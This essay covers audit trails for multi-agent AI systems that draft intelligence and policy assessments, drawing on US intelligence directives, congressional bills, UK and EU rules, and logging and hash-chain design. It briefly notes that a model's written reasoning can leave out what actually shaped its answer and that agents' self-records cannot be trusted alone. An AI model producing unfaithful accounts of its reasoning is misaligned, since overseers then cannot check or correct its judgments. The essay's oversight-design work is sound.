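# Audit trails for multi-agent AI systems that write intelligence and policy analysis

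## How AI agents write analysis, and what an audit trail is for

An audit trail is a time-ordered, protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what did each piece of work, when, and on what basis. Banks keep such records for payments, and hospitals keep them for access to patient files. Intelligence services and government departments now need them for AI systems that do parts of their analytic work. In more elaborate systems, several language models search for material, weigh it and draft conclusions, and the surrounding software can fairly easily store every step. Whether the stored steps let anyone hold the system's users to account is harder to determine and depends on how the system works.

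### Agents, handoffs and written reasoning

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions and tools, so that it can take several steps towards a task. Each turn of the loop starts with a model call, in which the software sends the model its instructions and the text accumulated so far. The model returns either finished text or a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a database. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the accumulated text and calls the model again.

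In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents with different roles produce one output by passing text or data to one another. The material that one agent passes to the next is called a handoff. Handoffs matter because the receiving agent often gets nothing else. If a search agent processes a forty-page document and passes on four lines, the drafting agent works from those four lines. If the search agent leaves out a phrase such as "according to one unnamed official", the drafting agent cannot detect the omission.

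Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before or alongside an answer. It reads much like a person's working notes, with options raised and rejected, and the software can store it along with everything else. It is the obvious place to look to find out how a system reached a conclusion.

The conclusions at issue are analytic judgments, which go beyond reported facts and usually come with a stated likelihood or confidence. William Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence in *AI and expertise* as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over "their senses and sense-making" to a service that can see and process what they cannot. The sensing produces reported facts, as when a satellite photographs a missile site or a source describes a meeting. A reported fact may be false, but a checker can trace it to its origin. Nobody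 can look up whether a government will fall next year, so a checker can only examine what that judgment rests on and how the analyst got from there to the conclusion.

In practice, the line between gathering information and analyzing it is less clear. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners, points out that deciding which information to credit, and how heavily, is already analysis. A search agent that keeps one document and drops another has therefore done some of the analysis before any agent with "analyst" in its instructions starts.

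### An invented case

In this invented example, a trade ministry wants to know whether a country will ban exports of a mineral within the next six months. Its analysis unit puts the question to a pipeline of eight agents. One plans the work, two search for documents and one rates the reliability of what they find. Two do the analysis, one arguing that the country will impose a ban and the other that it will not. The seventh drafts the assessment and the eighth edits it.

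During the run, the agents make 240 model calls and retrieve 60 documents. They produce a two-page assessment that cites 14 of those documents and concludes that a ban is "likely", with a probability of 70%. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for analytic writing, defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. A human analyst reads the assessment, approves it and sends it to the minister's office.

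The software has stored everything in a log of 1.2 million tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, so the log is roughly 900,000 words of English. At 250 words a minute, a person would need sixty hours to read the log and about five minutes to read the two pages.

### How far agencies have gone

Some agencies have described parts of such a system, and the CIA has said the most about its goals. On April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke in Washington at an event hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. He described a plan and disclosed something the agency had already done, and the evidence for the two differs in quality.

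Ellis promised "AI co-workers built into all of the agency's analytic platforms" within the next couple of years, according to a Politico story that Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes him as saying that such a coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would "help draft key judgments", tidy the wording and check whether a draft meets tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sound analysis. He expected the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of agents.

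The promise about thinking is hard to reconcile with the promise about drafting. Key judgments are the conclusions at the start of an assessment, and they are the part a busy reader is most likely to read. Whoever writes the first version of them has done a fair share of the thinking, even if an analyst later changes the wording.

The disclosure was that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The press accounts only paraphrase this disclosure, and their paraphrases differ considerably. Defense One wrote only that the agency had used AI to generate a report. Politico called the report "autonomous". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which retells Politico's account, calls it "fully autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026)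 described it as "written without human involvement". The host's own summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it the CIA's first "AI-assisted" report.

The report seems more likely to have been AI-assisted than written without human involvement, which would be much more surprising. The AI-assisted account comes from the organisation that ran the event, and it fits what Ellis said elsewhere in the speech. Politico quotes him as wanting to ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". (Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives a softer assurance that humans would stay "looped into the process", but that is the reporter's phrase.) It is unclear whether the report contained any analysis. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an enthusiastic write-up by someone who attended, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations,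 the part of the CIA that runs spies. Reports from that directorate typically pass on what a source said and leave the assessment to others. One blog post is weak evidence, but if it is right, the report may have contained no analytic judgment.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, put out machine-made intelligence before the CIA did. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the agency told an audience that it already used a template to label its AI-generated products "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that "no human hands" took part in applying the template or disseminating the products. Such products presumably stay close to reported fact, since they concern what is visible on the ground and where, whereas a forecast about a government's intentions goes further beyond the facts.

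Even so, expectations inside the CIA have changed quickly. Its AI chief, Lakshmi Raman, said in April 2025 that the agency had already put generative AI tools on its top secret systems (The Washington Times, 2025). Two months later, at an event where Raman spoke, the uses discussed for agents were in enterprise automation, away from the "mission edge" (FedScoop, 2025). By April 2026, Ellis was talking about key judgments. The agency's in-house scholars have pushed in the same direction, but with conditions. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), by Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, two of them CIA AI and digital strategists and the other a retired officer, says its concepts "rely heavily on substantial advances" in what AI can do with large and varied data. William Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst, is more impatient and warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the intelligence community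 may become obsolete if it doesn't change.

Later official statements push for speed but give little detail. On June 30, 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe spoke of "our widespread adoption of AI" but mentioned neither the AI-generated report nor the coworkers. In his prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he said that "only people can decide which path to follow". A Bloomberg-based report in Insurance Journal (2026) discussed the speech alongside President Trump's recent AI memo for defense and national security agencies, and noted that the memo did not directly specify how much human involvement the use of AI tools would require. In September, the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, said that AI would let analysts do work that now takes days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA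 wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Officials keep promising that a human will decide, but no public rule specifies what that person must read or check first. In the invented ministry, the approving analyst satisfies the promise by reading for five minutes. Speakers at the SCSP summit worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's confident output. An analyst with two well-written pages and a deadline is likely to show this bias.

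### Accountability needs someone who can ask

Accountability requires more than a complete log. In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a minister, a court, an inspector general or a parliamentary committee. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

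This definition is usefully narrower than everyday usage. An agency that publishes its records becomes more transparent, but it has not answered to anyone unless a particular body examines them. An office that writes long explanations does not meet the definition either if nobody may question them. The actor must also be someone who can face consequences, which points to the ministry's analysts and managers rather than the eight agents.

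The CIA went through something close to this in February 2026, over analysis from the previous decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, had reviewed hundreds of finished reports and identified some that it judged fell short of standards for tradecraft and independence from politics. An internal review under Ellis agreed. The CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had then ordered 19 of them retracted or substantively revised. The case had an actor, a body that examined its work, and a consequence. Bovens's full relation would also require that the people answerable for the reports have a chance to explain them.

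The episode also shows why the accused might want an audit trail as much as the accuser does. Trump and Ratcliffe had both vowed to root out an alleged left-wing tilt in the intelligence community, as Politico noted, so a sceptic could doubt the reviewers as readily as the reports. With a good record of how each report was produced, the writers could show what they had considered, and a third party could check the board's verdict. Finished reports rarely include that record, which the Cipher Brief's practitioners call a "lost layer of metadata". The alternatives an analyst considered and the doubts about sources are mostly left out. The practitioners propose giving the customer an auditable log of the analysis as the main product, with the finished report as a by-product.

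### Three questions about one judgment

Suppose the six months pass and the mineral is still being exported. The minister has spent money on a stockpile, and a parliamentary committee wants to know why the ministry expected a ban. The committee has the log and can ask the ministry three questions. The log will help much more with some of them than with others.

The committee can ask which searches the agents ran, whether any of them opened the foreign government's official gazette, what the editing agent changed, and who approved the text. These are questions about events, and the committee can use the event log to answer them. The log is the part of the trail that records prompts, model calls, tool calls, handoffs, edits and approvals. If the software captured everything and nobody has altered the log since, it can provide firm answers that the committee could hardly get any other way. A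 model can give different answers to the same question, as Raman observed in GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, so running the pipeline again would produce another assessment, not recover the first.

The committee can also ask what each claim is based on. This is a question of provenance, the recorded history of where a claim or document came from and what was done to it. Suppose the assessment states that the foreign mining ministry has drafted an export order, and cites a trade journal. The log will show that an agent retrieved the journal article and that the drafting agent attached it to the sentence. A person or another program has to compare the two to establish whether the article supports the sentence. The agents also retrieved 46 documents that the assessment never cites. Some were surely irrelevant, but others may have shaped the conclusion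 or contradicted it.

Finally, the committee can ask why the system reached its conclusion, such as why it gave 70% rather than 40%. The log contains pages of reasoning from the analysis agents, but a model produced that text too, and it can omit what actually influenced the answer. The Cipher Brief's practitioners keep judgment entirely with human analysts because they hold that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a faithful record of why it reached a conclusion. The CIA, by contrast, plans to have AI help draft key judgments.

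Suppose the planning agent's first instruction to the others included the phrase "the growing risk of a ban". The phrase may have raised the estimate by twenty points or had no effect. The committee can find the phrase in the log, along with the analysis agents' reasoning, where it never appears. But the committee can't tell from either entry whether the phrase made a difference.

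## Deciding what the record must show: intelligence and policy standards

The ministry's software stored 1.2 million tokens by default, though no rule required it. The log contains almost everything except a standard the committee could use to judge the work. The most detailed standards of this kind come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. They bind only those agencies, and ODNI wrote the central one in 2015, when people drafted the analysis. They are still a good guide to what a record is for, because each one implies something a checker must be able to see.

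### The nine tradecraft standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, sets five standards. The first four require analysts to be objective, stay independent of political considerations, deliver in time to be useful and draw on all available information. The fifth requires their products to follow nine tradecraft standards. Each agency has to evaluate its products against the standards, and ODNI reviews products across the agencies and reports its findings to Congress. Since 2015, ODNI has amended the directive to strengthen the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints about bias and to require annual training, but has not changed the nine tradecraft standards.

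The first of the nine is that a product should identify the sources and methods behind its judgments and describe whatever makes them more or less credible, such as their age, motives and access to the facts. If the ministry's trade journal relied on one unnamed official, the minister should learn that from the assessment.

The second is about uncertainty, and here ODNI separates two things that readers easily confuse. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen. Confidence is how solid the analyst thinks the basis for that estimate is. Someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. To keep the two apart, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also fixes the words for likelihood:

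| Probability | Term | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale stops people from using "likely" to mean anything from 51% to 95%, but some of its bands are wide. Suppose the planning agent's phrase about "the growing risk of a ban" raised the ministry's estimate from 58% to 78%. The assessment would have used "likely" either way, so a reader who saw only that word could not tell that the estimate had changed.

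The third standard requires a product to separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, and to state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it. Under the fourth, the product should assess plausible alternatives and name signs that would make them more or less likely. This standard applies to the product, so the argument that no ban is coming has to appear in the two pages that the minister reads. Having an agent in the ministry's pipeline whose whole job is to make that argument is not enough to comply.

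The remaining standards cover relevance to the customer, clear argument, consistency with earlier judgments, accuracy and visual material. Under the standard for clear argument, analysts should also acknowledge significant information that weighs against their judgment. Under the accuracy standard, they should not avoid difficult judgments merely to lower the risk of being wrong.

A checker who wants to apply the nine standards to the ministry's assessment needs different material for each:

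| Standard | What a checker needs | In the ministry's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describes sources and methods | The sources, plus the process record for the methods | Whether the trade journal is as reliable as the assessment suggests |
| 2. Explains uncertainty | The finished text for the wording, the process record for the number | "Likely" fits 70%, but only the log shows what each analysis agent estimated |
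| 3. Separates information from assumptions and judgments | The sources | Whether the draft export order is a reported fact or an agent's inference |
| 4. Assesses alternatives | The finished text, plus the process record for how the agents weighed them | The no-ban case must be on the page, and the log shows what the drafting agent cut from it |
| 5. Serves the customer | The finished text | Whether the minister learns what a ban would do to supplies |
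| 6. Argues clearly | The finished text for the logic, the process record for omissions | Only the log lists the 46 uncited documents |
| 7. Explains change from earlier judgments | Earlier published products | Whether the last assessment of this country agreed |
| 8. Is accurate | The process record, and eventually the outcome | What the agents could have known, and whether the ban came |
| 9. Uses visuals where helpful | The finished text | Whether a chart of export volumes would help |

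Reviewers can check much of an assessment's compliance with these standards from the finished text, because ODNI wrote them for products. This focus on products is also the standards' main weakness for audit trails. An assessment can satisfy the fourth standard by discussing an alternative that never had a chance of changing the conclusion. Checking accuracy depends most on the process record. The outcome alone is weak evidence of whether a forecast was sound, since events forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten.

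### Sourcing that a reader can use

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, turns the first standard into detailed rules for endnotes. It covers product types that agencies designate, which rest mostly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. Its basic unit is the source reference citation, a numbered endnote that lets the reader find the source. An analyst must supply one whenever the text names a source directly, as in "according to", and whenever a specific piece of analysis, such as a judgment, an alternative view or a confidence level, depends on a source.

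Two other devices describe the sources cited in the endnotes. One is the source descriptor, a short account of a source's quality that covers things like possible bias, deception or outdated information. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document and must flag and explain any substantial change. These details are easily lost in a handoff.

A source summary statement describes which sources matter most to the key judgments, where the sources corroborate or contradict each other, and how strong they are as a group. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them, and considers them more important as the number of sources grows. If nine of the ministry's 14 cited documents merely repeated the same journal article, the minister would learn that from the summary statement.

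The directive requires enough sourcing for readers to judge and retrieve the evidence "while avoiding exhaustive source listings". A related rule suggests why, since it allows analysts to add a second kind of citation, the appended reference, for background or further reading, but not solely to show how much research they did. A list of sixty documents makes an assessment look well researched without showing which of them support the 70%.

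So the ministry could not satisfy ICD 206 by attaching the 46 uncited documents, much less the log. The US standards require someone to select the sources that matter and explain them. In a complete log, nobody has selected the sources, and the only explanations are those the agents happened to write.

The log is useful for checking the selection, though. Suppose one of the 46 documents was a speech in which the foreign mining minister ruled out a ban. ICD 203 would have required the assessment to acknowledge the speech, but nobody could tell from the endnotes that it had been left out. The rule on originals creates a similar problem. ODNI wants each citation to point to the most original source in a usable form, which is sensible advice for a person who has read that source. In the pipeline, the endnote would lead to the full document, but the drafting agent had seen only a search agent's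 extract.

ICD 206's retention rules are also limited. Agencies must keep the product with its full sourcing as a document of record. The directive does not require them to keep search queries, drafts or notes, though other records rules may. For sources that change or vanish, such as web pages, phone conversations and chat transcripts, the producing agency must keep a record for at least one year. If the product has a stated time horizon, the agency must keep the source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

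Read literally, the last provision works badly for short forecasts. The ministry's forecast covers six months, so the ministry could delete its saved web pages on the first day anyone could tell whether the forecast was right. The one-year minimum presumably still applies, since the longer periods seem meant for long-range estimates. Even then, the pages might be gone by the time of an inquiry that started a year after publication.

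In December 2024 ODNI supplemented these rules with ICS 206-01, a standard on citing open-source material that extends citation to AI tools. This helps readers see that a model was used in the work. But a citation treats the tool as one more source, which is poorly suited to a pipeline in which eight agents choose the sources, rate them and write the conclusion.

### What ICD 505 adds for AI

ODNI's general policy on AI, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came a month later. Avril Haines signed it three days before leaving office as director. It covers AI systems from acquisition to removal, and only a few of its provisions concern individual judgments.

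One of these requires AI systems, including their hardware, software and data, to be auditable for performance and for compliance with guidance. The agency that runs the system performs the periodic audits, and its personnel must be able to review and verify the results. This arrangement can catch a failing system, but it gives outside bodies no right to see how a particular assessment was produced.

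The directive also requires agencies to track "AI provenance", which mainly means the history of a model rather than the history of a claim. Agencies must document each model in a central registry. The parliamentary committee in the invented case could use a good registry entry to learn which model the drafting agent ran on, but it would have to look elsewhere to learn why the assessment mentions a draft export order.

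The provision closest to an audit trail is a single sentence on data, which requires traceability between AI inputs and AI-derived outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". ODNI does not define "practicable", and in a multi-agent pipeline, what is practicable depends on what one wants to trace. Storing every prompt, document and handoff is clearly practicable, but showing which of those inputs moved the estimate to 70% is far harder. An agency that kept a complete log could plausibly claim to have met the requirement, while a critic could object that the log does not show which inputs shaped the outputs.

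Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's "machine-generated GEOINT" template is one such notice. Agencies can withhold the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods, and intelligence agencies can invoke these reasons fairly often.

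Under ICD 505, intelligence personnel remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace its recommendations, though this requirement does not guarantee that they can do so in practice. Where relevant, agencies must also design and deploy AI so that personnel can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. These older directives therefore already apply to AI-assisted analysis, and ICD 505 leaves analytic bias to ICD 203.

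ICD 505 exempts AI tools that are free to the public, unmodified and used lawfully on public terms from all but its risk management provisions. An analyst who asked a free chatbot to tidy a paragraph would still have to follow the sourcing rules for the product, but only the risk management provisions of ICD 505.

ODNI has since amended the directive, but only to reflect three executive orders of January 20, 2025 that repealed an earlier order on diversity in the federal workforce. The provisions on auditing, traceability and responsibility did not change. The directive still refers to President Biden's executive order on AI, even though one of those January orders revoked it.

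A bigger weakness is that the policy depends on an official who may not be in place. ICD 505 makes a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community accountable for implementing it and responsible for setting up the model registry and producing much of the detailed guidance. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether anyone holds the position.

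### The bills in Congress

Both intelligence committees in Congress have taken up AI in their annual authorization bills. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, matters most for analytic standards because section 603 would write them into the National Security Act of 1947. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes this simply as codifying ICD 203, but the bill's text departs from the directive in several ways.

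The bill is stricter in tone than the directive. It uses "shall" where the directive mostly uses "should", and it drops the directive's general allowance for a product's purpose and production timeline. It is also narrower, covering only products that draw on multiple types of intelligence. Agency heads would have to develop metrics for compliance and use them to evaluate individual performance and inform Congress.

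The most useful addition is a section in each product that explains its tradecraft. It would cover sourcing, uncertainty, the line between information and judgment, alternatives, and consistency with earlier analysis. The bill exempts products under 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary. A tradecraft section would be an obvious place to tell readers which parts of an assessment AI agents wrote, but Section 603 doesn't require that or mention AI.

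One change in the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would make checking harder. ICD 203 calls for the product itself to acknowledge significant contrary information. Under the bill, the analyst must "consider" contrary information, and the passage on argument no longer requires the product to show it. A checker can look for an acknowledgment on the page but can't easily tell whether an analyst considered something, let alone whether an agent did. The practical harm may be small, since the bill still requires a treatment of alternatives and lets ODNI keep stricter guidance in force.

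Section 703 deals with AI directly but cautiously. On labelling, it orders only a study of whether agencies should label information that AI has generated or materially modified, and how to preserve those labels as the information moves through the system. On AI agents, it starts with a review, due within a year, of how agencies control the agents' access to information. The reviewers must consider whether agencies can trace each agent's actions to a cleared person on whose behalf it acts. ODNI would then issue guidance. When drafting it, ODNI would have to consider policies for logging agents' actions and the inputs to those actions.

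ODNI only has to "consider" a logging rule, so it could decide against one. The logging is also mainly for security, since the same clause calls for ways to reverse actions that are unauthorised or that threaten the confidentiality or integrity of information. Such a log would show that an agent had opened a file without authorisation, but it might contain very little about how an agent reached a judgment.

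The section may not even cover analytic pipelines. To count as agentic under its definition, a system must be able to act directly on information systems, data or outside services. The definition excludes systems that "solely" generate informational or advisory output for a human to act upon. The ministry's pipeline could be classified either way. Its search agents query databases, which is arguably a direct action on an information system, but its final output is just two pages of advice. An agency that wanted to avoid the rules could reasonably argue that they did not apply.

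The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill is stricter about targeting. Section 706 would require labels on AI outputs used to develop intelligence that could inform lethal strikes. Each label would name the model, its task and a point of contact, and would have to stay visible to anyone who later handled the data. The committee understandably put lethal force first. Its bill shows that Congress can ask for durable, specific labels, but it would not require them on ordinary assessments.

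Section 705 could matter more to accountability than any of the labelling provisions. It would require ODNI to send the congressional intelligence committees regular classified reports on novel uses of AI that agencies were considering for the coming year, including the risks and any tests of those uses. If an agency planned to have AI agents draft key judgments, Congress might then learn of the plan before the agents began drafting.

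The House Intelligence Committee's (2026) summary of its bill lists more money for frontier AI models, a larger role for the National Security Agency's AI security centre and more sharing of information about AI threats. It lists no counterpart to the Senate's codified standards or guidance on agents. The House bill would, however, support ICD 505 by establishing in law the chief AI officer, a post the directive relies on. The Senate bill would abolish another such post, the community's chief data officer, who is supposed to set standards for documenting training data.

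Neither bill has a clear path to becoming law yet. The Senate committee reported S. 4615 in May 2026 and published its written explanation on August 5. The House committee approved its own bill, H.R. 9624, by voice vote on July 20, which BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation-tracking service, lists as the latest action. Either could still become law as part of a larger bill, since Congress passed the previous year's intelligence bill as one division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists House texts for the 2027 defense act but no compromise with the Senate.

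### Policy analysis outside the intelligence agencies

A trade ministry would look first to civilian rules, and the UK government's are among the best known. In 2015, HM Treasury published *The Aqua Book*, its guidance on producing quality analysis for government. The book followed a Treasury review of the models that departments rely on, launched after errors in the 2012 competition for the West Coast rail franchise. Under the guidance, different people should commission the analysis, do it and assure its quality, with more checking where a mistake would have more serious consequences.

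*The Aqua Book* comes closer than ICD 203 to calling for a process record. It says analysts should document their checks so that someone else can see whether the analysis does what it should. It also says analysis should be repeatable, meaning that the same inputs and constraints lead to the same outputs. Unlike a spreadsheet, a pipeline whose answers vary from run to run can't meet that standard, so the ministry would have to settle for a record that lets a reviewer follow the original run.

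The ministry also has a problem with the separation of roles, because nobody there was responsible for assuring the quality of the work behind the two pages. The editing agent can't take that role, since it is part of the same pipeline and nobody oversees it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes logging a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Other articles require providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

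The date makes little difference to systems like the ministry's, because the Act probably won't apply to them at all. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which covers most intelligence work. For civilian bodies, the high-risk category depends largely on a list of uses such as hiring, border control and policing. Forecasting another country's trade policy isn't on the list, but systems that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations are. Oddly, Article 12 wouldn't require a log of the ministry's agent that rates the reliability of sources, even though it does similar work.

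### Whether ICD 203 needs revising

Harvard's Belfer Center published an argument in 2024 that ICD 203 needs revision for AI, and the Cipher Brief published the argument again in 2026. The directive's wording partly supports this. It requires analysts to work "with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning" and asks them to state their confidence in the basis for a judgment. If agents produced the 70%, it is unclear whose confidence the ministry should report. The approving analyst could honestly state their own confidence only after studying evidence that the agents had already filtered.

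The standard on accuracy has a similar problem. ODNI wants the message the customer receives to be the one "the analyst intended to send". In the ministry's pipeline, no person intended any message until the assessment was finished. The analyst then adopted a message the drafting agent had written. That may be good enough, but it is plainly not what ODNI meant.

One argument for leaving ICD 203 unchanged is that a minister needs to know how likely a ban is, how good the sources are and what else might happen, whoever or whatever wrote the assessment. A separate standard for machine-written products could also easily become a lower one. And ICD 203 has never required a record of what actually persuaded human analysts, whose reasons, like an AI system's, are partly hidden and sometimes tidied up afterwards.

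The current text already directs analysts to identify the methods behind their judgments, which would surely include a pipeline of eight agents. It also lets agencies create supplementary standards for their own missions, so the CIA could require fuller disclosure without waiting for ODNI. Section 603 of the Senate bill would preserve that freedom while making the core standards hard to weaken, because guidance could expand on them but not contradict them.

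The nine standards seem right for the finished product, even if reviewers have difficulty applying them consistently. A human analyst's reasons can also be hidden, but the analyst can be called before a committee and questioned about a missing document or a change of mind. The agents in the ministry's pipeline can't be questioned this way because they stopped running when the assessment was done, and the person who approved it may know nothing about the 46 documents.

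ODNI could instead deal with much of this by amending ICD 206, which already requires agencies to keep the sourced product as a document of record. For products that AI agents helped write, the amended directive could require agencies to keep four more things for as long as the product itself: the instructions to each agent, a list of every document retrieved, each analysis agent's estimate, and the changes between the first draft and the final text. This file would be a small fraction of the ministry's 1.2 million tokens, and the reader of the two pages would never need to see it.

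## Recording what each agent did

An agency can keep the instructions, documents, estimates and edits behind an assessment only if its software records them during the run. The agency therefore has to decide, before the first model call, what its event log will record.

### Events and fields

A workable procedure follows the run from start to finish:

1. Before the run, the software stores the question, the instructions for all eight agents, the exact version of each model and the settings that control how varied its answers are.
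2. Before each model call or tool call, it writes a record of the request.
3. After the call, it writes a second record with the result, including errors, timeouts and searches that found nothing.
4. At each handoff, it stores the exact text that passed and names the sender and receiver.
5. When a person opens, edits or approves the text, it records who did so, when, and what they changed.
6. At the end, it writes a closing record with the total number of records.

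Writing a record both before and after each call takes more space, but it exposes failures. If a search crashed, the committee would find a request with no result, whereas recording only results would leave no trace of the search.

The log should also cover abandoned runs. An official could run the pipeline five times, send the minister the assessment with the most convenient probability and delete the logs of the other four runs. The remaining log would describe that run accurately but badly mislead anyone using it to learn how the ministry arrived at 70%.

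Each record needs enough fields for an outsider to place the event and check it. Two records from the ministry's log might look like this:

| Field | Search agent summarises an article | Analyst approves the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 112 | 655 |
| Time | 09:14:07 | Opened 11:47:10, approved 11:52:25 |
| Who or what acted | Search agent 2 | Duty analyst, by staff number |
| Model version | Supplier's exact identifier | None |
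| Instructions | Search instructions, version 7 | None |
| Input | Instructions and article | Final two-page text |
| Tool result used | Full text of the trade-journal article | None |
| Output | Four-line extract, handed to the reliability agent | Approval for release to the minister's office |
| Parent step | 111 (fetching the article) | 654 (editing agent's final version) |
| Human edits | None | None |

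The input and output fields should hold the full text or point to a stored copy. Pointers are more practical because the software resends the accumulated text with every model call, so a log that copied each input in full would repeat the planning agent's instructions many times.

The parent step field links each record to the steps it built on. It has to allow more than one parent because a draft usually builds on several extracts. Together, these links form a provenance graph, which shows which earlier texts were used to produce each text.

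The agents should not write these records themselves. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that an agent's record of its own behaviour may be useful for monitoring, but cannot on its own settle a dispute with a third party. It calls for a separate service to keep the records, and for each tool to record the request it actually received, whatever the agent reported. In the ministry, the software that carries text between the agents, the models and the databases is the natural choice for recording, since every call already passes through it.

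### Joining technical events to human decisions

Many organisations keep technical logs in one place and approvals in emails and tickets, so investigators struggle to match an approval to the version of the AI system it covered. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording technical events and approvals in a single log.

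The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters report events from the software that trains, deploys and runs a model. People also record their decisions in this layer. The store layer puts these events and decisions into one time-ordered log that users can add to but can't rewrite without being detected. The use layer lets an auditor check that the log is intact, filter it and export the parts relevant to an inquiry.

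Human decisions come in three forms. An approval authorises something, such as putting a new model version into service. A waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each record includes the name of the person responsible, their reasons, any conditions and the supporting documents.

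The conditions of approval could matter a lot to the parliamentary committee. Suppose a manager had approved the ministry's pipeline for background briefs but not for forecasts like this one. The technical log would show a run without errors, and only the approval record would show that nobody had authorised the ministry to use the pipeline for this question.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is feasible. It records events during model training and deployment, and includes a command-line tool for entering approvals, waivers and attestations and a function that checks the log for alterations. They did not test it with auditors or in a working organisation. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements, and their two case studies, about a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, are hypothetical.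 They leave to future research how auditors would use such a log and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour.

The design would also need additions for a multi-agent pipeline. Its core fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, which helps an auditor establish which version was running and who approved it. They do not identify the run, the handoff or the parent step. The ministry could record these in the free-form "details" field, but an auditor could not rely on other agencies to record them the same way.

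### How a hash chain exposes changes

Whoever runs the ministry's servers could edit the log after the forecast failed. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different hash. For a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash.

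In a chain, the software calculates each record's hash from the record and the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)`

Here `r_i` is the record, `h_{i-1}` is the previous hash, `||` joins the two end to end, and `H` is the hash function. The first record has no previous hash, so the software uses an agreed starting value.

A toy version is easy to check with a calculator. Let `H` be the remainder after dividing by 97, and let the starting value be 11. The three records are probabilities from the ministry's run: 80% from the agent arguing for a ban, 45% from the agent arguing against, and 70% from the drafting agent. After the forecast fails, someone changes the 45 to 68 so that the two analysis agents seem to have roughly agreed.

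| Record | Original | Original hash | Altered log | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1180 → 16 | 80 | 1180 → 16 |
| 2 | 45 | 1645 → 93 | 68 | 1668 → 19 |
| 3 | 70 | 9370 → 58 | 70 | 1970 → 30 |

If the forger changes only the record, the log still lists 93 as the second hash. A checker who recalculates it gets 19 and knows that something is wrong at record 2. A more careful forger would also replace the last two hashes with 19 and 30. The altered log would then pass every internal check, because anyone who can rewrite the records can also rewrite the hashes.

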